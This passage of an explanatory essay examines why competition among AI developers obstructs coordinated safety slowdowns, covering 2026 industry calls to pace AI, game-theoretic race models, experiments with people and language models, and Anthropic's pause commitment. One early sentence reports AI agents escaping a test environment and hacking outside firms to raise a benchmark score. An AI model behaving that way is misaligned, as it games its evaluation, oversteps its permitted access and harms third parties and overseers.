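# How self-interest among AI developers, investors and critics obstructs joint action on AI safety

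## What joint action on AI safety means and who would have to take part

Joint action on AI safety means that competing AI developers, or the governments that oversee them, accept the same restraint at the same time. This can range from a shared test before release to a halt to training. Until 2026, most calls for such restraint came from sceptics, academics and campaigners. That year, the companies began to call for it too. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow the rate at which its models improve. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon after noon, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the whole sequence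 took nine hours.

Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. In the meantime, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and their models had kept improving. Yet Associated Press reporters noted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that, in theory, any of the companies could have slowed its own work at any time. The heads of four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace within a day, but their companies still had not agreed on what that pace should be or how to hold one another to it.

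### The calls of 2026

The idea of slowing AI goes back at least to a 2023 open letter. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general models) to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The next week Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary,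 according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The title of Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the first day's count of signers. By August the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was quoting 1,324.

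The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request was more modest than many headlines suggested. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, and their reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

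Support varied by company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a tally from the evening of 28 July, when the signatures equalled 9.8% of Anthropic's staff numbers on LinkedIn, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Amodei signed the letter. According to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, Altman did not, although OpenAI endorsed the text and he said the company had helped to shape it. A few per cent of staff cannot speak for a company, but the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders, who have more say than most employees over the pace of its work.

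Amodei's September essay went further, because it asked for slower progress now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which had sped the field up since roughly the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei thought a more capable swarm of agents could turn into a catastrophe. The plan had three steps:

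1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to its models and practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
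3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman published a different scheme, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, with shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Hassabis also endorsed a British call that day for a global pact on human control. By then the three companies agreed that someone should set limits, but each backed its own version.

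### What the parties might agree to

The lightest form of joint action is a shared safety standard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, exchanging information and pooling resources as ways rivals could cooperate. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed something more formal, a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, though Rubio-Licht (2026) points out in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the talks had begun before that month's alarm. A shared standard has wider support than other forms of joint action. Anthropic's co-founder Jack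 Clark claimed in July that everyone at the frontier now favoured third-party testing (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A standard is also easy to agree to, since a company that passes the test can go on as fast as before.

A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, short of a halt. It requires a measure of that rate, and the companies have not agreed on one. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures. He objected, however, that loss does not measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The choice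 of measure matters commercially because, under a limit on loss alone, a developer that was strong in reinforcement learning would give up less than one that was not.

A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic has written, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." People use the word loosely. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen call that wait a pause too.

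Laws can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Some American states already have such laws, and on 3 September the lawmakers behind three of them called recent incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei wants to add a federal law that sets minimum requirements, which states may exceed. It would leave companies liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, otherwise a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with him about liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

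A treaty would extend the restraint to other countries. According to ABC News, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. He considered a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. His analogy was with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

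### Who would have to take part

Berkowitz counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the four biggest developers, and a slowdown would have to start with them. It would also have to include developers who are behind, in the United States and in China, because they would gain ground while the leaders waited. Some of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Nobody can recall such a model once it is published, so any limit has to apply before then.

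Chip makers and cloud firms supply the computing power, so they could help to enforce a limit or help others to get round it. In July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading chip maker, Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in support of open models. Willison noticed that Anthropic did not sign. Four days after the letter appeared, senior researchers at several of the companies that had backed it signed "Pacing the Frontier". The two positions are compatible in principle, but they conflict once someone proposes a limit that would cover open models.

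Investors and lenders have paid for the companies' growth, and some staff hold shares. Many who signed the July letter therefore asked for tools that could one day lower the value of what they own.

Other parties have no models to slow down but can help or hinder an agreement. Safety organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, might serve as the outside examiners. Some critics of the industry do not trust the companies to regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, and he answers the title's question with the subtitle "Not Dario Amodei". Critics of a slowdown include David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, who argues that restraint would let adversaries catch up.

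Governments would also have to take part. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act on the September calls. But the federal government had already shown that it could hold a model back. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan, however, describes a process with few rules and little transparency.

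### Self-interest, insincerity and honest disagreement

Self-interest is what an actor could gain or lose in money, reputation or position against rivals, whether or not the actor is sincere. Karpf observed that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September while telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) expresses concern that competition and the need to justify their valuations were driving the two leading companies.

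Standing means reputation, which has practical value, for example in recruiting. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, those companies became much more interested in the practice. Position against rivals is a separate interest, because a company can grow richer and still fall behind. Amodei had this interest in mind when he promised that a coordinated slowdown would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

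People can sincerely believe claims that serve their own interests. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks it worth noting that Amodei's company is winning the race. A stake in the outcome is a good reason to check a claim, but it is not proof that the claim is false.

Honest disagreement about risk is different from both. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small", and on that view it helps if a careful company leads. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so in his view a race to match them would achieve too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%. People that far apart would want different policies even if none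 of them had a financial stake in AI. Compensation may win over a company that fears losing money, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a deal's terms are too weak to prevent a disaster.

### The collective action problem

A collective action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects would both do well if they stayed silent, but each does better by informing on the other. Suppose that developers A and B can each slow down or race, and that higher numbers mark outcomes a developer prefers. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

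| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 2 by slowing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had slowed. Talking alone does not change this, because B still does better by racing even if it believes A's promise to slow. Axios applied the dilemma to the July letter, writing that AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but whoever slows alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat."

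Some developers have held back a little on their own, although on these numbers none ever would. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. So a short delay seems to hurt a developer less than the table implies, or the companies care more about safety than the table assumes. But these are small steps. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast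 as a year before, and a six-week delay offsets little of that.

Countries face the same choice. Without a treaty, Amodei would support democracies slowing AI development by no more than their lead over China, because he thinks a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects that had not slowed pull ahead.

An outside authority can change the payoffs. If a government fined any developer that raced by 2 points, racing would yield 1 when the rival slowed and −1 when the rival raced, against 2 and 0 for slowing, and both developers would slow. The companies say they want roughly this from Washington, with one set of rules for everyone and a neutral party to check compliance. This also makes whoever writes the rules very important, which raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it should restrain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares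 it to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Sacks used the term for Amodei's November outline almost as soon as it appeared.

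## Why a developer races even when it would prefer that all slow down

Real developers can change their choice every week, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma, who choose only once. They can watch a rival, speed up when it does, and stop when the danger looks too great. In economic models that allow for this, two developers that both want a slowdown can sometimes keep to one without a government forcing them. But the same two developers, with the same motives, can also race towards a disaster that neither wants.

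### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later work on AI races builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care takes time, so a team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI succeeds. If it fails, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

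A team that takes a little less care is more likely to win, but a disaster is also more likely if it does. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these two effects balance at a care level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, e is how bitter their rivalry is, and μ is the range of skill, which is large when skill counts for more than cutting corners. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 each settle on a care level of 0.5, and half of their races end in disaster. With five such teams, 80% do.

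Both rivals would gain if both took full care, because each would still win half the time and the winner's AI would always work. But they don't both take full care, because once one does, the other can improve its chances of winning by taking less. If the two teams minded each other's success only half as much, both would take full care.

Each team in this model decides only once, before the race, so the model leaves out the offer developers now make publicly to slow down for as long as their rivals do.

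### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when such an offer could work. Their paper opens with Amodei's September essay and is dated twelve days later. It models two developers that care only about profit and can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at any moment. A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds.

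Fudenberg and Koh represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions as a level they call the safety threshold. It rises at a fixed rate g, more slowly than a racing developer's capability. No disaster can happen while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, whichever of them caused it.

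Until then, a developer with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The value of the whole future to the developer is

V = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt − Λ(t)) · e^(αA(t) − βB(t)) dt

where r is the rate at which the developer discounts later profits and Λ(t) is the risk that has built up by time t. The term e^(−Λ(t)) is therefore the probability that no disaster has happened yet. Research costs nothing in this model, so the danger is the only reason to go slower.

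Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a developer always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position relative to its rival and the safety threshold. If it is level with its rival, it races up to the threshold and then advances with the threshold at speed g. If both have overshot the threshold by a little, they pause until safety catches up. If they have overshot it by a lot, they keep racing, because the wait would be long and existing models stay dangerous during a pause. A developer that is behind races to catch up. One that is ahead does whatever benefits it most, which may mean going a little further before stopping to let its rival catch up.

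A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither developer can gain by changing its own while the other keeps to its plan. Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem sorts the possibilities by the level of risk, λ. (Where risk varies with distance, they use the constant risk that would make racing worth the same.)

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
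- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not.

Both cutoffs compare the danger with the profit growth lost by slowing down. A developer that drops from speed 1 to speed g gives up capability at the rate 1 − g, and so profit growth at the rate (1 − g)α. If its rival slows as well, the developer gets (1 − g)β of that back, because the rival takes less of its business. Slowing together therefore costs (1 − g)(α − β), while slowing alone costs (1 − g)α. In the middle region, the danger is large enough to justify the loss from slowing together but not the larger loss from slowing alone.

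The distance between the cutoffs, (1 − g)β, depends on how much a rival's progress hurts a developer commercially. If developers did not hurt each other this way, the middle region would disappear, and each would slow down exactly when slowing was best for both.

Restraint is easier when the danger is greater. If the risk is large enough, a developer will hold back even against a rival that always races. Faster progress on safety helps too, because a developer that keeps pace with the safety threshold gives up less when that threshold moves quickly. Patience also helps, at least when the risk grows as developers go further, because a patient developer gives more weight to the worse dangers later in the race.

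### A worked example

The following calculation, which is not Fudenberg and Koh's own, puts illustrative values into their formulas. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and let the risk be 0.7 per unit of time once the leading developer passes the threshold, however far beyond it the developer goes. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the risk falls between them.

Suppose both developers start level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate 0.5 with no risk, so the future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 to each. If both race, their profits grow at rate 1 but they face a risk of 0.7, so the future is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.7) = 0.370 to each. Each would be about 8% better off if both paced.

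Now suppose that each had to pick a speed and keep it for ever.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 0.400, B gets 0.400 | A gets 0.270, B gets 0.455 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.455, B gets 0.270 | A gets 0.370, B gets 0.370 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so both developers would race. But A can get 0.455 only if B keeps pacing while A pulls ahead. Under the pacing strategy, B starts to race as soon as it falls behind. A would then get 0.370 from racing, less than the 0.400 it already had, so it has no reason to race.

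Mutual racing is just as stable. If A expects B to race whatever happens, A gets 0.370 by racing and 0.270 by slowing down. Slowing down would lose A more than a quarter of its value without reducing the risk, which is 0.7 either way because B's models are over the threshold.

A developer with a head start can make things a little safer by slowing down, since its own models set the level of danger until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the lead is small and the rival never slows. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it holds to the threshold until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it races for a gain of 1.5%. With a gain that small, a modest concern for the public might change the leader's choice, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to support if developers count any of society's losses as their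 own. That could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some short delays on their own in 2026.

Talking also helps more here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because in the middle region a developer that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too. The September endorsements could in principle have moved the companies from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one, if each had believed the others and been able to see what they did next.

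The same question about who would follow arises between countries. In the discussion under Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 model, opposed a pause by the United States alone. Shulman argued that, without an agreement strong enough to hold, such a pause would narrow the American lead over China and leave both countries less slack for safety work just when their systems became most dangerous. A commenter called Larks was less sure, suggesting that China might gain a large enough lead to be careful, feel less hurry and pause too, or slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman saw some truth in the point about copying but still expected the gap to close. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Larks's second possibility is the pacing equilibrium, and Shulman doubted that China would play it.

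### When a rival's progress stays hidden

All of this depends on B noticing at once that A has sped up. But developers use their newest models internally before they release them, and outsiders may learn of a jump in capability only later. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. A developer that cheats can race for the whole lag while its rival still paces. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but by then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it can keep permanently.

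With the values of the worked example, cheating is worth 0.455 − 0.084 × e^(−2.2L), where L is the lag, and pacing is worth 0.400. At a lag of 0.1, cheating is worth 0.387, so pacing is still better. At a lag of 0.5, cheating is worth 0.427, so pacing collapses. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.197. This break-even lag can't be converted into weeks because the model's unit of time has no fixed length, but it is the time in which a racing developer would raise its own profits by about half if its rival stood still.

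The lag matters only when the risk is in a middle range. If the risk is too low, no amount of openness will sustain pacing, and if it is above (1 − g)α, pacing survives any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that between these levels, developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator.

Armstrong and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two bitter rivals with μ = 1 cause a disaster in 50% of races when neither knows either team's skill, and in 67% when both know both teams' skills. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. The results differ because a developer in the 2013 model can use this knowledge only to judge how careful it can be without losing, while one in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also respond to a rival's cheating. The prospect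 of that response keeps the rival honest. Openness would then help developers that expect to keep dealing with one another, but could do harm in a final sprint where nobody expects to have time to respond.

### More than two developers, and other gaps in the model

Fudenberg and Koh's result rests on strong simplifications. In the model, there are only two developers, and neither can influence the rate at which safety advances. In reality, a company that slows its capability work can move people and computing power to safety, as Anthropic has done with some of its staff. That would raise g and make pacing easier to sustain. Both developers in the model also know exactly how dangerous their position is and agree about it, whereas real developers disagree widely.

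In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three or more developers. Each decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them.

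Gan asks how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. If N developers act under a common rule, the answer is r, their monthly discount rate. For a developer that races, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how far an early arrival improves the odds and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With three developers and Gan's values, the common rule requires a month to cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25%, and a racing developer requires 8.3%. Discounting supplies 0.25 points of the 8.3. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only its own third of the danger. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

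Three racing developers get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Even a rule that could delay arrival by no more than a year would lower the chance to 47%. A developer that adopts the common pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway to that pace.

The share of the gap in risk that is due to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap disappears. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger its own work adds, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes amplify each other, since a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also less reluctant to chase the prize.

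The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, as they do in the scenario. The calculation therefore gives the strength a contest would need to produce such a race, but does not show whether the real contest is that strong. The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers along the way. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, the contest's average share of the difference drops to 44%, which is still large.

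Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model each developer gains as much from hurrying as before. More safety work would still help. In the model, requiring every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the developers would also race faster, which would undo part of the gain.

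Gan's other result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would voluntarily slow to the common pace. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan does not model.

### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave in a technology race, whereas models describe what a calculating developer would do. The researchers recruited volunteers online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in the race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

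In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

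A winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules create a sharp temptation. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 units at a maximum risk of 60%, and about 7 at 90%. Yet a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival that never did would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player would run only a 10% risk of losing it, and could expect about 99 units. (At a maximum risk of 10% there is no dilemma, because mutual Unsafe play yields about 61 units.)

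The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe somewhat more often, 64.0% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

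They then used regressions to look for other patterns, and the table gives coefficients from two of these for round 2 onwards. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe became more likely. The fuller regression lets the factors affect one another, and its coefficient for a lead applies when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round.

| Factor | Simpler version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
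| Rival played Unsafe last round | 0.832 | 0.607 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.065 | −0.296 |
| Player chose Unsafe in round 1 | 0.207 | 0.217 |
| Player chose Unsafe last round | 0.007 | −0.193 |

The rival's last move stands out because the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when that move was Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of developers that respond to one another's speed.

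The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so a player who was behind was more likely to take the risk. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the other direction. When the analysis leaves out the first-round choice, position has no clear effect in either case.

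The rival's influence is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, its coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the association may come from pairs that started out unsafe and stayed that way. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these numbers as cause and effect, and they say they looked for the patterns after their predictions had failed.

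The game also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurts only the winner that took the risks, so the experiment does not test whether people hold back when a disaster would be shared. Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary the competition itself either, as every player had a rival. The experiment does show that people often choose speed when mutual restraint would pay both players far more, and that raising the private penalty from 60% to 90% did not measurably deter them.

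### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano played it 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

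The models' play also varied less than people's, which these averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. The human players used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded more to the level of risk.

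In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of rounds) than when it was leading (20%), which fits the idea that falling behind leads players to take more risks. But when the researchers told it that it was an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models.

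The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race in only 22% of cases and the expected payoff in 17%. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral letters also changed how it played. The game results are therefore poor evidence of how companies behave, or even of how AI agents would behave if companies put them in charge of such decisions. They do illustrate that players with identical incentives can behave very differently, depending on what they understand and want.

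### Trapped, unconvinced or ambitious

The models above assume that developers know the danger and would like everyone to slow down. Such a developer races only because the others do. Sharpe describes the whole industry this way, saying that people might privately agree the race is madness but do not want to be the one urging caution while others surge ahead.

Matthew Barnett rejected that description in a comment on the essay in May 2025. He argued that a factory can dump its waste on other people, but extinction would kill a developer's own founders and staff too. They also hold billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would make worthless. The benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach almost everyone, not just the company that finished first. So each developer already weighs much the same harms and benefits as society does. On this view, developers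 go fast because they think the risk is lower, or the gains higher, than their critics do. Barnett called that a dispute about facts and forecasts, which is different from a failure to coordinate.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model and in Gan's, developers race even though a catastrophe would destroy everything they all have at stake, so the point about shared ruin does not settle the matter. Barnett's other premise, about who gets the benefits, matters more. If a rival's progress harms a developer very little, then β is close to zero and the middle region almost disappears. Medical breakthroughs would reach many people, but a developer depends on revenue from customers, and a rival with a better model can take them away. The trap is real to the extent that rivals take customers away.

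Barnett's claim that some developers are simply unconvinced is stronger. In the worked example, a developer that put the risk at 0.3 instead of 0.7 would value joint racing at 0.435 and joint pacing at 0.400, so it would want to race even if every rival offered to stop. Evidence of danger might change its mind. Two developers can also interpret the same incident in ways that put them in different regions of the model, so that one offers a slowdown and the other sees no reason to accept.

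Other developers want to win. An ambitious developer may believe in the danger and still prefer the outcome in which only its rivals slow down, worth 0.455 in the example. The motive may be money, fame or the wish to make a great discovery, but it can also be more principled. Someone who fears a dictatorship with advanced AI more than an accident at home has a reason to build advanced AI first, and so does someone who trusts their own company's caution more than a competitor's. A company that thinks this way will see its lead as a safety measure and will find it hard to accept a deal that requires giving up that lead.

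Most companies probably employ all these kinds of people. Most staff did not sign the July letter, but they may have doubted the risk, been ambitious, or been wary of speaking in public.

One way to tell whether a developer is trapped in the race or wants to win it is to look at what it asks governments for. A trapped developer should lobby for limits that bind everyone, while going as fast as it needs to in the meantime. Not lobbying for them suggests that it does not really want a slower pace. Several leading companies publicly called for shared limits in 2026, which supports the view that they are trapped, although their lobbyists may be asking for something different. Their speed proves little either way. Anthropic sped up while it called for a slowdown, as one would expect of either a trapped company or one that wants to win.

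Even lobbying for limits is imperfect evidence of a developer's motives. An ambitious developer that is ahead would welcome a rule that kept its rivals from catching up, and an unconvinced one might back a mild rule to help its reputation. Support for a limit that would erase the developer's own lead would be much stronger evidence, since neither of them would have much reason to offer it.

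## Voluntary safety promises and the clauses that loosen them

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, almost regardless of what its rivals did. No developer came closer before 2026 to offering to give up its own lead. Anthropic withdrew this unilateral commitment in February 2026, before it had ever had to pause. By then, other developers had written release clauses into their own policies, which let a company relax a promise in certain cases, such as when a rival moves first.

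### How Anthropic's promise to pause came undone

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. The company would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

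The promise was easy to keep at first. Anthropic (2026) recalls in announcing the policy's third version that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces. The company had defined the lower safety levels in detail but left the higher ones, which would require expensive safeguards, largely blank.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, version 2.0 added a broader exception in a footnote. If any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government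 to act.

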